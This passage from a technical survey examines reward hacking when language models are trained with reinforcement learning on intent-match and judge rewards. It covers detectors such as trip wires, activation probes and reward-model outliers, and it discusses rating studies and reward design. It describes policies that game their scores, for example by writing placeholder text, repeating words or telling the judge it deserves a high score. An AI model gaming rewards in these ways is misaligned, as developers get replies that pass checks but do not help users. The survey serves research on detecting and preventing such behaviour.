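| InfoRM outliers | The inside of a specially trained reward model | Preference reward models |
| Energy loss | The inside of the policy | Preference reward models |
| U-Space | The inside of a language model that reads the reply | Ready-made pairs of replies, without a training run |

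### Trap instructions

Guo and colleagues trained language models to follow instructions with precise requirements, such as a word count or a format. Scripts checked the requirements that a program can verify, and an LLM judge checked others, such as style. One instruction was to write a blog title inside double angle brackets. A model could pass the script's check by writing the word "title" inside the brackets instead of an actual title.

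The researchers turned instructions like this into traps, which they called trip wires. Each trap has a list of exploits that a program can recognise. The exploits fall into four types: copied placeholders, dummy list entries, trivial repetition to reach a required length, and copied section markers. The hack rate is the share of traps where the policy's reply matches at least one listed exploit. The traps play no part in the reward, so training does not teach the policy to avoid them.

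When the researchers trained a model with scripts alone, its hack rate reached 65.74%. One policy was asked to say whether a restaurant review was positive or negative, with some words in italics, and it replied, "IT IS *ITALIC TEXT* OF *TEXT* IS SO *TEXT* OF THE DAY". A KL penalty did not prevent the hacking. A version trained without an extra check on whether the reply did what the user wanted had a high hack rate, but it scored 90.0% on IFEval, a benchmark of instruction following, which was higher than every complete system in the paper.

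Guo and colleagues also report that the extra check, IntentCheck (where "intent" means the user's goal), lowered the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. The 14.53% is far below the peak for scripts alone, although they say that removing the LLM judge's criteria raised the rate only slightly. The 14.53% and the peak probably describe different models or stages of training.

Trip wires are the easiest of these detectors to adapt, because they need only the policy's replies. For an intent-match reward, a trip wire could be a pair of conversations that differ in one important detail. In one, the customer's parcel has arrived broken, and in the other it hasn't arrived. If the policy gives the same advice in both, that is counted as a hack. A match can be innocent, since "Send us your order number" may be the right first step in either case. The developer should compare the policy's hack rate with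 the reference model's and read a sample of the matches.

The method detects only exploits that somebody has listed, so a low hack rate may mean that the policy has found a new one. The rate is also measured on traps, which are designed to provoke hacking, so it is weak evidence of how often hacking occurs in ordinary conversations.

### Outliers in a reward model

InfoRM is a preference reward model with a compressed layer in the middle. Training encourages this layer to keep information that helps predict which reply people prefer and to discard the rest. The layer represents each reply as a list of numbers, s.

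The detector first collects these lists for replies from the imitation-trained model and calculates their mean, μ, and covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. For each reply from the policy, it then calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

The distance d measures how far the reply is from the average, relative to the normal spread in that direction. A small shift produces a large distance if imitation replies hardly vary in that direction. If the imitation replies follow a roughly normal distribution, d² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability that an ordinary reply would lie at least this far out. The detector flags replies for which this probability is under 0.01. If each reply were described by only two numbers, the threshold would be a distance of about 3.0.

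A rise in the share of flagged replies is the warning signal. The share should be about 1% if the policy has not changed, because the test is designed to flag about 1% of ordinary replies. In Miao and colleagues' training runs with a standard reward model, the share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. They report that hacked replies were consistently outliers across four language models and fifteen datasets.

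GPT-4 judged which replies were hacked, using a supplied list of known signs that included excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. The result therefore shows that outliers match what GPT-4 considers hacking, and both methods could miss an exploit that looks ordinary. A flagged reply could also be an improvement, since the distance only measures how much a reply differs from those of the imitation model. For example, replies might be flagged because the policy learned to give much more specific advice.

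A developer could apply the same calculation to an intent classifier's internal layers, but would have little reason to trust the result. When Miao and colleagues replaced InfoRM with a standard reward model, the outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked replies. Training also doesn't teach an intent classifier to represent usefulness, because its labels don't contain that information.

### Energy loss in the final layer

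A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In the energy-loss study, the energy of a list is the sum of the absolute values of its numbers. A layer's energy loss is the energy of its input minus the energy of its output, averaged over the tokens of the reply. If the final layer receives (3, −2, 1) and produces (2, −1, 1) for one token, the energy falls from 6 to 4, a loss of 2.

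Miao and colleagues found that energy loss in the policy's final layer rose gradually during reinforcement learning and was much higher in hacked replies than in normal ones. The pattern held for four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, in both dialogue and summarisation. GPT-4 again identified the hacked replies, and its judgements agreed with people's more than 95% of the time.

Energy loss also rises in normal training, so a rise alone does not indicate reward hacking. The researchers associate hacking with an "excessive" increase, but their definition sets no numerical limit. A developer would have to find a limit for each model by labelling some replies by hand.

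The paper also offers a theoretical explanation. It proves an upper limit on how much a reply can depend on the prompt, and this limit falls as energy loss rises, up to a certain threshold. Above the threshold, the limit rises again and the argument no longer applies. Even below the threshold, a reply's actual dependence on the prompt doesn't have to fall when the limit does. The experiments provide more direct support, because replies with excessive energy loss also depended less on the conversation according to the perplexity measure.

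For an intent-match reward, that perplexity measure may be more useful than energy loss because it detects loss of context directly, and the developer can compute it from a model's token probabilities without examining its layers.

### Reading hacked replies from internal activations

Braun and colleagues mainly studied how language models represent uncertainty, but they also tested whether their method could detect reward hacking. They used 100 pairs of replies from the *School of Reward Hacks* dataset, covering 33 ways of cheating. Each task states how the reply will be scored. One reply in each pair is written to game that score, and the other is a proper attempt at the task. In one pair, the task was to explain photosynthesis clearly, and the hacked reply included a statement to the judge that it deserved a high score for clarity.

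The researchers fed each reply to a language model as though the model had written it, and recorded the model's internal activations at the end. They averaged the difference in activations between hacked and genuine replies over 70 pairs, and found the words closest to the result. For one model these included "joke" and "fake", and for another "bizarre" and "absurd". They used the top fifteen words to define a direction in the model's activations, and scored new replies by how far their activations lay along it.

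On the remaining 30 pairs, the AUROC was between 0.902 and 0.926 for the three models tested. When the researchers held out every example of one cheating method and tested on those examples, the AUROC was between 0.914 and 0.969. Reply length alone gave an AUROC of about 0.6, so the detector was not simply picking out longer or shorter replies.

The detector's flags would be less reliable in practice than in these tests, because half of the test replies were hacked. Suppose 2% of a policy's 10,000 replies are hacked, and the detector catches 75% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. These rates are realistic for an AUROC of about 0.92. The detector would flag 150 hacked replies and 980 genuine ones, so only 13% of the flagged replies would be hacked. Reading only the flagged replies would still save time, but a flag would be weak evidence that any single reply was hacked.

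The method worked best on replies that sounded absurd, such as strings of jargon, and worst on invented citations and excessive politeness, which read like normal text. Braun and colleagues conclude that it does not detect an intention to cheat. The test could not have shown such an intention, because the models never chose to write the hacked replies. With intent-match rewards, the detector would probably catch garbled instructions but miss empty ones such as "You should do something about that", which also read like normal text.

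*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) tested a related method on models as they wrote. Signs of hacking often appeared in the activations before they appeared in the final output, which could let a developer flag a reply before it is complete. The pattern differed between models, and the experiments used only one reward hacking benchmark, so a developer would need labelled examples from their own policy to calibrate such a monitor.

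## Measuring the gap between intent match and usefulness

Detectors can find useless replies that pass the intent check, but a developer also needs to know how much more or less useful training made the model. To measure this, the developer must have people rate replies from before and after training, and must then compare their ratings with the pass rate.

### The quantities

Suppose readers judge each reply as either useful or not. Let p be the pass rate, u₁ the share of passing replies that are useful, and u₀ the share of failing replies that are useful. Overall usefulness is then

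u = p × u₁ + (1 − p) × u₀,

and the proxy gap is p − u. The table gives an invented case.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Useful, among passing replies | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Useful, among failing replies | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Useful overall | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Proxy gap | 0.06 | 0.55 |

The reward rose by 41 points while usefulness fell by 8, so the gap grew by 49. If passing replies had stayed as useful as before, the higher pass rate would have raised overall usefulness to 0.59, a gain of 10 points. But passing replies became less useful, which lowered overall usefulness by 18 points.

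A fall in u₁ has two likely causes. The policy may have switched to stock phrases, or it may now pass in conversations where passing replies are rarely useful. To tell these apart, the developer can compare passing replies from both models within the same kind of conversation.

### Why the change matters more than the level

The gap also equals the share of replies that pass but are useless, minus the share that fail but are useful. In the invented case, this is 0.22 − 0.16 before training and 0.57 − 0.01 after it. The two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out before training, so the small gap then was not evidence that the classifier tracked usefulness. If half of a model's replies passed but only the other half were useful, the gap would be zero even though the reward was wrong about every reply.

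The level of the gap also depends on how strict the raters are. Suppose stricter instructions halved the share of useful replies from both models. The gap before training would rise from 0.06 to 0.31, although the model had not changed. The growth in the gap during training would change much less, from 0.49 to 0.45.

A growing gap doesn't prove harm either. In the earlier example of perfect training on a hard score, the gap grew from 2 points to 49 while usefulness rose from 0.38 to 0.50. Developers should always report the change in usefulness along with the change in the gap.

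### How many ratings to collect

With n independent ratings, the 95% margin of error for the usefulness rate u is about 1.96 × √(u(1 − u)/n). For 300 ratings and u near 0.5, the margin is ±0.06. The pass rate adds almost nothing to the gap's margin of error, because the classifier can score thousands of replies with little compute.

With 300 ratings per model, the margin of error for the difference between two models is ±0.08, as large as the fall in usefulness in the invented case. The developer could be sure that the gap had grown but could barely establish that usefulness had fallen. Halving the margin would take 1,200 ratings per model.

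Testing both models on the same conversations makes the comparison more precise, because some conversations are easier than others for both. Suppose that only the old model's reply is useful in 54 of 300 conversations, and only the new model's is useful in 30. The difference is still 8 points, but its margin of error shrinks to ±6 points.

Rating the same reply again adds less information than rating a new one. Ramamurthy and colleagues' human study used three ratings for each of 100 replies. If two people's ratings of the same reply have a correlation of 0.2, those 300 ratings are worth about 214 independent ones. A better plan with a similar budget is to have one person rate each of 300 replies and two more people rate 60 of them, which is enough to estimate agreement roughly.

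### Setting up the rating study

The developer picks the conversations at random before seeing any replies, then generates replies from both models with the same sampling settings. Raters see one conversation and one reply at a time, in shuffled order, without the model's name or the classifier's score. The instructions should define usefulness, for example as whether the reply would help the person do what they were trying to do. In casual chat, where nobody has a problem to solve, raters can judge whether the reply is a sensible thing to say next.

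Raters should judge human-written replies mixed in with the model's. They will find some of the human replies useless too, particularly greetings and replies that depend on facts they don't know. If raters call 75% of human replies useful, a model at 49% is 26 points short of a realistic target.

Raters could instead see two replies and choose the better one. This is often more sensitive to small differences, but it doesn't give a proxy gap, because a model's win rate is not on the same scale as its pass rate.

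### Two questions that divide the gap

Raters should answer separately whether each reply is useful and whether it has the target intent. They should judge usefulness first, because checking the intent may make an empty reply seem better than it is. The intent question needs a "no clear intent" option for garbled text.

In the invented case, suppose the developer collects ratings of 300 replies from the trained model. The classifier passes 288 of them, but raters find 170 of those useless. They find 4 of the 12 failing replies useful. The table shows how raters might judge the intent of the 174 replies where the classifier's result and the usefulness rating disagree.

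| | Raters say the intent is right | Raters say the intent is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passes but is useless | 130 | 40 |
| Fails but is useful | 1 | 3 |

The 130 replies result from an under-specified label and account for 43 points of the gap. The 40 replies are classifier errors and account for 13 points. The 4 useful replies that the classifier rejected reduce the gap by about 1 point. One of them had the right intent, but the classifier missed it. The other three had a different intent from the target but still helped, as a clarifying question can.

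Correcting the classifier's errors on these replies could therefore close at most 13 of the 55 points. It might close fewer, because a reply with the wrong intent may also be useless for other reasons. Some of the 40 may also reflect ordinary disagreement about labels, since the experts who labeled DailyDialog agreed only 78.9% of the time. Asking the same question about human replies that pass shows how much disagreement to expect.

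### When raters disagree

Raw agreement between raters can mislead because some of it occurs by chance. If two raters each call half of the replies useful, they will agree 50% of the time by chance, so 75% agreement is halfway between chance and perfection. If each calls only 10% useful, they will agree 82% of the time by chance, so even 85% agreement is poor. Researchers therefore use measures that correct for chance, such as Krippendorff's alpha.

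Random mistakes by raters also make the difference between two models look smaller. Suppose raters misjudge 15% of useful replies and 15% of useless ones. The measured difference is then 70% of the real one, so a fall of 8 points looks like a fall of 5.6. When agreement between raters is low, a finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that training did no harm.

Rating mistakes that favour one kind of reply are worse than random ones, because more ratings don't average them out. Raters in a hurry may call a fluent, polite reply useful without checking whether it answers the question. The developer can test for this by adding a few well-written but plainly wrong replies.

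### Using an LLM judge in place of people

An LLM judge can rate thousands of replies, but its errors may differ between the two models. Suppose people find 49% of the old model's replies and 41% of the new model's useful, while the judge rates 50% and 60% as useful. The judge is off by 1 point on the old model but by 19 on the new one, so its ratings show a gain of 10 points instead of a loss of 8. A developer should therefore have people rate a sample of each model's replies, measure the judge's average error on each sample, and subtract it from the judge's result for that model on the larger set.

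Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman's *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) compared judges' ratings with human ratings on 50 DailyDialog samples. The strongest judge, Claude Opus 4.5, had a correlation with human ratings of only 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style, even after the researchers had worked extensively on its prompts. The correlation exceeded 0.5 for similarity of meaning to the human reply and for completeness of information. These numbers are imprecise because the sample was small, but they are a reason to check a judge on the exact question it will answer.

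### A DailyDialog model trained on a judge's score

Gandhi and colleagues then used the two better criteria as a reward. They wanted a model that could predict what a person would say next, so they measured how human its replies were, not how useful. The reward also came from a judge that compared each reply with the human one, rather than from an intent label. The study is still close to intent-match training because it uses the same dataset and takes its target from one recorded reply.

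The policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and a separate copy of it was the judge. The researchers split the conversations into 76,052 training examples and used GRPO with 16 replies per example. Each criterion was worth 0 to 1, so the maximum reward was 2. One version of the policy replied directly, while another first wrote out its reasoning. The KL penalty was weak, although the paper gives its coefficient as 0.001 in one place and 0.01 in another.

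The researchers also trained the same model to imitate human replies. Two people compared each model's replies with the human replies in 100 conversations. They saw the two replies in random order, without labels, and chose the more appropriate one or called a tie.

| Model | Final judge reward (out of 2) | Mean log-probability of human replies | Win rate against human replies |
|---|---|---|---|
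| Before training | – | −3.56 | 36.50% |
| Imitation | – | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Judge reward | About 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge reward, with reasoning | About 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, but neither judge-trained model won a single comparison. Before training, the same model had won more than a third of its comparisons. Writing out its reasoning raised the policy's reward but made its predictions of human replies much worse.

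The paper doesn't state the unit of the log-probabilities. They are probably averages per token in natural logarithms, because −3.56 for a whole reply would mean the untrained model gave the exact human wording a probability of almost 3%. If so, perplexity was about 35 before training, 81 after training on the judge's score, and 27,000 after training with reasoning.

A model can write good replies even if it assigns a low log-probability to human ones. For example, a policy that always gave one excellent reply would assign a low probability to anything else a person might have said. The human comparisons are better evidence, though they measure appropriateness in everyday conversation. Raters could probably also tell which reply came from a judge-trained model, since those replies were often much longer than a normal turn.

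The models trained with the judge wrote overlong replies, restated details of the conversation, asked needless questions and repeated recent turns word for word. Some replies offered several alternatives in parentheses, perhaps because each alternative was another chance to match the human reply. Filtering and a reward based on length stopped some of these exploits but led to others.

Gandhi and colleagues report that all the exploits worked less well against Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger judge that was too expensive to use during training. But the policy had learned these exploits by training against the weaker judge, so the comparison doesn't establish how exploitable Opus would have been as the reward.

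The method for choosing the judge also has a weakness. Human ratings correlated with Opus's at just over 0.5, and so did Qwen's. Two correlations of 0.5 are mathematically compatible with any correlation between human and Qwen ratings from −0.5 to 1.

### Training on the likelihood of human replies

Gandhi and colleagues also tested a method that needs no judge. Imitation training already raises the probability of the human reply directly. To add reasoning, they had the model write a train of thought z about conversation x, then measured the probability it gave to the human reply y. Training maximised the average of ln π(y|x,z) over the model's own thoughts. This average is a lower bound on the log-probability of the reply with all possible thoughts taken into account.

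Each update made the human reply more likely after a given thought. It also made a thought more likely if it helped predict the reply better than the other thoughts in its group of 16. Mean log-probability reached −1.24, and the win rate reached 49.75%, about level with the human replies.

This method trains on the log-probability, so the improvement in that measure is partly expected, even on new conversations. The win rate is an independent check, but with 200 judgements its margin of error is about 7 points. This method's win rate is clearly different from those of the judge-trained models, but not from plain imitation's 47.25%.

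A chatbot that is supposed to help also needs to do more than sound human. When someone said their cat had run away, the trained model offered sympathy and then added, "I've got a cat too. She's very cute." A person might well say this, but it does little to help someone whose cat is missing.

### Curves of reward against true quality

Measuring usefulness at several points during training gives a curve. The best-known curves come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings were too expensive for so many measurements, so the researchers replaced people with a preference reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels for pairs of replies, then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

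The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, the gain in the gold score fitted

best of n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d),

where α sets the initial gain and β how quickly errors in the proxy erode it. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = exp(α/β − 1). All the gain is gone at 2.7 times that value of d, or about 7.4 times the KL distance.

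The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using groups of up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted results for groups of up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data delayed or reduced the decline. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL distance and had almost the same proxy gap. The researchers tested only these two sizes, so this is thin evidence that larger policies don't exploit a reward more.

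Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to replies unlike those the proxy learned from, and compare this to a proxy that ignores relevant features. An intent label ignores relevant features from the start. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If a proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, choosing replies with a higher proxy score still improves the true reward on average. If the reward and noise have equal variances, the true reward rises half as much as the proxy on average, so the gap between them grows but quality doesn't fall.

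The gold model was an imperfect model of human preferences, so the curves leave out any harm that people would notice but the gold model would miss.

### The closest curve to intent-match training

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) found a similar curve on DailyDialog in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2 with PPO, using only the hard intent-match score as the reward and no KL penalty. Their evaluation score, averaged over five runs, rose until about 48% of replies matched the target intent, then fell. The runs that Ramamurthy and colleagues started from GPT-2 ended close to this turning point, at 47.4% and 49.0%.

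The evaluation score averaged three measures of word overlap with the human reply and three measures of variety and length, and it included no human ratings. Moskovitz and colleagues say they chose measures for which Goodhart's law held with both of their rewards, and did not aim to model human preferences. The fall therefore partly results from how they selected the score. It shows that replies lost variety or overlap as intent match rose, but it does not establish 48% as a limit beyond which people find replies less useful.

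### When quality falls without rising first

In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on 84 held-out legal questions fell from 50% to 33% over the first checkpoints, between steps 15 and 45 of 476, while the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088. The logged KL distance at step 45 was only 0.007, so a developer who waited for a large KL distance before stopping training would have stopped far too late. Three checkpoints are too few to fit a curve, and 84 questions leave a wide margin of error.

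Wang and colleagues describe a problem in which scores rise but quality eventually falls, across reinforcement learning, direct training on preferences and selection among finished replies. Wahi is more cautious about this pattern, citing a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of selection among finished replies. In that analysis, true reward could improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. Wahi's caution seems right for intent match, because perfect training on a hard score can raise usefulness to a plateau, as in the earlier example, while a soft score that favours stock phrases can lower it.

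### Forecasting the first part of the curve

Ratings collected before training can predict what light optimisation will do. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, approximate the gain in human-rated quality at a small KL distance k as

A × √k + B × k.

A is √2 times the covariance between score and quality, divided by the standard deviation of the score. B measures how the gain starts to curve as optimisation favours high-scoring items. Two rewards can be equally correlated with quality but have different values of B.

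For a hard intent score, A is √2 × √(p(1 − p)) × (u₁ − u₀). The untrained model in the invented case has A = 0.18 and B = −0.008, so the forecast at k = 0.1 is a gain of 5.5 points, close to the 5.4 given by the exact formula for the best policy. Yet full training lowered usefulness by 8 points. Raising the pass rate from 55% to 96% requires a KL distance of at least 0.44, well beyond the maximum of 0.1 that Choi and colleagues tested. A good forecast is therefore a reason to begin training, but ratings are still needed afterwards.

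Choi and colleagues tested their forecasts on human ratings of summaries, translations and stories, using 30% of the items to predict results for the other 70%. The two-part formula had a smaller error than A alone. It also beat a forecast based only on how consistent the ratings were, because raters can agree perfectly about quality while the score tracks something else. When the researchers trained a real model, it gained about half of what the ideal policy would have gained at the same KL distance, and a reward model, rather than people, measured the gain.

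### Reporting the reward as the result

An evaluation is circular if its main evidence of success is the score that training raised. A higher score on new conversations shows that the policy learned to earn the reward, but not that its replies became more useful.

Zhang and Ive (2025) provide a partial example in *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation*. They trained GPT-2 to suggest replies for therapists, using conversations from the television series *In Treatment*. After each reply, the model also produced a label for the therapist's emotion, such as "neutral" or "sadness". The reward combined text quality, emotional alignment, relevance, empathy and positive sentiment. Emotional alignment, which rewarded the model for producing the annotated label, had the highest weight, 1.2 out of a total of 4.8.

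Emotion accuracy in the abstract is 99.34%, against 66.96% for GPT-2 before any training. This is the accuracy of that same label, so the headline result largely measures the reward. It is also weak evidence about the quality of the reply itself, because the model could write a cold or useless sentence and still add the correct label.

The label was also easy to guess because most of the therapists' turns in the data were neutral. Zhang and Ive acknowledge that the model overfitted to that label, and all three sample replies in the paper are labeled neutral. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of a model that always answers "neutral". That baseline would show how much of the 99.34% required understanding the conversation.

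The fairer comparison is with the imitation-trained model that reinforcement learning started from. The table includes GPT-4o-mini's ratings of 100 samples and METEOR scores on a second dataset of emotional-support conversations.

| Measure | Relation to the reward | Imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the emotion label | Directly rewarded | 92.29% or 95.37% | 99.34% |
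| Emotional validation (1–5) | Close to the empathy term | 1.53 | 1.64 |
| Relevance (1–5) | Close to the relevance term | 1.74 | 1.83 |
| Practical helpfulness (1–5) | Not rewarded | 1.48 | 1.49 |
| METEOR on the second dataset | Not rewarded | 0.035 | 0.029 |

The paper gives two different accuracies for the imitation model, one in a table and one in the text. The largest gain was in the label that training rewarded, while practical helpfulness hardly changed and stayed near the bottom of the scale. Some measures outside the reward also improved, including word overlap with the therapists' replies on the original dataset, so the results don't suggest that training made the model worse.

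Zhang and Ive also read some of the replies and found a problem that label accuracy could not have revealed. When a user wrote that an ex kept texting and they didn't know how to respond, the model sometimes answered, "So you're not sure how to respond?" The researchers suspect this was caused by the relevance term, which rewarded replies for being similar in meaning to the user's message.

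## Changing the reward to close the gap

The right change to the reward depends on why useless replies score well. In the invented rating study, under-specified labels accounted for 43 points of the proxy gap and classifier errors for 13, so even a perfect classifier would have left most of the gap. Developers will probably still repair the classifier first, because the rest of the training program can stay the same. A stronger KL penalty is also easy to try, but it limits good changes as well as bad ones. Training on the likelihood of human replies needs no classifier, though it teaches a model to sound human more than to help.

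### Repairing the classifier

A classifier that takes the conversation as input, as well as the reply, can label an ambiguous "yes" correctly. To detect off-topic replies too, it needs an extra label, such as "doesn't fit", and examples of it. Human replies moved from other conversations are easy-to-get examples, provided they have the same intent as the replies they replace. Otherwise the classifier may learn that an unexpected intent means a poor fit, and reject clarifying questions. A policy can still get a high score from this classifier by repeating the customer's words. "You should do something about being charged twice" is as empty as "You should do something about that", but it looks more relevant.

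Accepting several intents helps when a good reply goes unrewarded because one person happened to choose a different intent. In the earlier case, people give advice 60% of the time and ask a question 40% of the time. Giving those intents 0.6 and 0.4 credit would change nothing, because those are already their average rewards. Giving full credit to any intent that a reasonable share of people would choose removes the incentive to give advice every time.

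To find the acceptable intents, the developer can ask five people what they would do at each point. If 40% of people prefer an intent, the chance that none of the five picks it is about 8%, compared with a 60% chance that a single reference reply misses it. This takes about five times as much annotation. It also weakens the check, because every reply passes where all four intents are acceptable, and elsewhere the policy can use whichever accepted intent has the easiest stock phrase, such as "What do you mean?"

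The developer can also collect high-scoring nonsense from a training run, have people label it, retrain the classifier and start the policy again from the reference model. This works for the garbled reply D, "Bank the call should twice payment do", which people would label as having no clear intent. It won't catch the empty reply B, "You should do something about that", which is still a directive. To catch B, the developer would have to split the label into specific and empty directives, relabel the data and, in effect, build a usefulness classifier.

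A policy may find new exploits after each repair. *RL-ADA* (Narayanan, Rajgarhia and Mukherji, 2026) describes a similar contest between two dialogue models, a bank's support agent and a simulated customer that tried to make the agent use the wrong tool. After each match, the researchers retrained one model on recent conversations, 70% failures and 30% successes, to correct its mistakes without losing existing skills. The agent's win rate over five matches was 59%, 68%, 56%, 64% and 62%. It rose each time the agent had retrained and fell each time the customer had. Each figure has a standard deviation of about eight points, so the swings could partly be chance. A similar mix of new exploits and ordinary replies would be a sensible starting point for retraining a classifier.

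Using several classifiers makes the errors of any one harder to exploit. Suppose each of three classifiers passes 20% of garbled replies and rejects 20% of good ones, and their errors are independent. If a reply must pass all three, under 1% of garbled replies get through, but only 51% of good ones do. A majority vote passes about 10% of garbled replies and 90% of good ones. Classifiers trained on the same dataset will share many errors, though, so the real benefit will be smaller. All three would still pass reply B. At least one more classifier should stay out of the reward as an independent check.

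### Adding a check for usefulness

If a label is under-specified, the developer should add a second measure, such as a classifier trained on people's usefulness ratings or an LLM judge that answers yes or no. The result depends heavily on how the developer combines this measure with the intent match. The table uses the earlier example of the customer whose card was charged twice, on the assumption that the usefulness check is always right and that the intent classifier labels the garbled reply a directive.

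| Reply | Right intent | Useful | Weighted sum | Product | Usefulness with an intent bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Ring the bank today and dispute the second charge." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: "You should do something about that." | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| C: "Is one of the two payments still marked as pending?" | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.7 |
| D: "Bank the call should twice payment do." | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

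The weighted sum is 0.75 × intent + 0.25 × usefulness. With these weights, B and D, which are empty but have the right intent, score three times as much as C, the helpful question. In a GRPO group of these four replies, B and D would each have an advantage of +0.23 and C would have −1.61. A weight above 0.5 on usefulness would put C ahead of B and D, but an empty reply with the right intent would still beat an empty reply with the wrong one. If all the replies in a group were useless, training would still encourage those that passed the intent check.

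Multiplying the two scores means that a reply gets no reward if it fails either check. B and D now get no reward, however confident the intent classifier is, but neither does C, so all three have an advantage of −0.58. Multiplication therefore keeps all the intent classifier's false rejections and adds those of the usefulness check. If the intent classifier passes 80% of good replies, the usefulness check passes 90%, and their errors are independent, only 72% of good replies pass both.

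The last column shows a compromise, usefulness × (0.7 + 0.3 × intent). A reply must be useful to get any reward, and a useful reply with the wrong intent loses 30% of its reward. The advantages are +1.31 for A, +0.63 for C and −0.97 for B and D. This design seems the best of the three when the target intent is only one person's choice. But it depends heavily on the usefulness check, and an empty reply that passes by mistake still gets the full reward.

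### Terms with different spreads

The weights in a summed reward can misrepresent how much each term matters when the terms vary by different amounts. Suppose the intent match is 0 or 1, while an LLM judge gives almost every reply a usefulness score between 0.5 and 0.7. Even if each term has a weight of 0.5, the intent match decides the ranking. A reply that passes the intent check and gets the judge's lowest usual score earns 0.75, while one that fails and gets the highest usual score earns 0.35.

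In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematics tutor on scores for eight qualities, including accuracy, guidance and emotional support. They calculated a separate GRPO-style advantage for each quality and then averaged the eight, so that a quality whose scores varied widely could not dominate. They also rounded each score to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 before calculating the advantage.

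Rounding would stop GRPO from magnifying trivial differences between soft intent scores, since 0.985 and 0.990 both round to 0.9. But it would exaggerate small differences at the boundaries, where 0.79 rounds to 0.7 and 0.81 rounds to 0.9.

Using separate advantages doesn't solve the problem of the helpful question. For the four replies above, averaging an intent advantage and a usefulness advantage gives +0.79 for A, −0.21 for B and D, and −0.37 for C. Because the other three replies have the target intent, C's penalty for lacking it is larger than B's penalty for being useless. The developer still has to decide how much weight to give the target intent.

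### What gates cost in practice

*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety-classification task that uses a product of four scores. The model reads a request, writes out its reasoning, describes the user's intent (their goal) and labels the request safe or harmful. The training data pairs 1,275 difficult requests with descriptions and labels written by people.

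| Factor | Full credit | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 1 for the required structure and a clean ending | 0.5 for minor extra text, 0.1 for rambling, 0 if a program cannot read the output |
| Harm label | 1 if correct | 0 |
| Length of the intent description | 1 if within 50–150% of the human description's length | 0.5 |
| Match with the human description, according to an LLM judge | 1 for a good match | 0.5 for a decent match, 0.1 for a bad one |

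A wrong harm label therefore gets no reward, while a correct label with a bad description gets up to 0.1. Ferrao and colleagues write that this structure prevents reward hacking, but their ablation measures accuracy, which doesn't directly test that claim. The average F1 over five safety benchmarks was 0.818 when the reward included only the format and label factors, and 0.836 when it included all four.

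The ablation removed the length and intent factors together, so the gain can't be credited to either one. The full reward gave worse results on two of the five benchmarks, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two averages overlap slightly. Still, the harm labels measure success independently, which makes this better evidence than a rise in the reward would be, but a dialogue model has no comparable labels for usefulness.

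On 100 descriptions, the judge agreed with an expert's decision to accept or reject 74% of the time, compared with 80% agreement between two people. It accepted a quarter of the descriptions that the expert rejected. The researchers chose the sample to include a balance of verdicts, so these rates may differ in training, where a policy can also learn which bad descriptions the judge accepts.

Gates can leave a policy with nothing to learn from. If 10% of replies pass every gate, about 43% of groups of eight contain no passing reply, and GRPO gets no signal from those groups. Ferrao and colleagues had a related problem when they started from a model already trained to imitate the human descriptions. The model skipped the required reasoning section, so its format score was zero and it received almost no reward for several epochs (passes through the training data). It eventually recovered and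 reached an average F1 of 0.826.

They also tried DAPO, which is related to GRPO but discards groups whose rewards are too similar. It discarded so many groups that training ended early, but the model still reached 0.824. Partial credit can reduce this problem. In the compromise for the four replies, failing the intent check multiplies the reward by 0.7 instead of 0, so useful replies with the wrong intent still provide a signal.

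Chang and colleagues used a single gate that set every score to zero if the tutor didn't complete the tutoring process, so the tutor could not earn points for kindness in an unfinished lesson. With reinforcement learning, the average score rose from 81.5 to 88.6, but dialogues also grew from 6.8 rounds to 16.7. The gate may have contributed to this growth, since it penalized stopping early and the reward did not limit length. However, the researchers did not remove the gate in their ablation, so its effect is unclear.

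A penalty for extra turns, added next, shortened dialogues from 15.0 rounds to 6.9. The average score rose slightly, from 92.1 to 92.9, but the score for guidance fell from 93.3 to 88.6. The penalty could not push a dialogue's score for any quality below the lower edge of its rounding band, so it did not make a short, poor lesson score higher than a long, good one.

The paper's own reward model produced these scores, so the increases are partly circular. The number of rounds is a direct count and doesn't have this problem. In blind comparisons, teachers preferred the final tutor to the untrained base model in 64% of cases and the base model in 31%. The students in training were simulated, so the comparisons reflect the quality of the lessons, not how much anyone learned.

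### Sums that include a label

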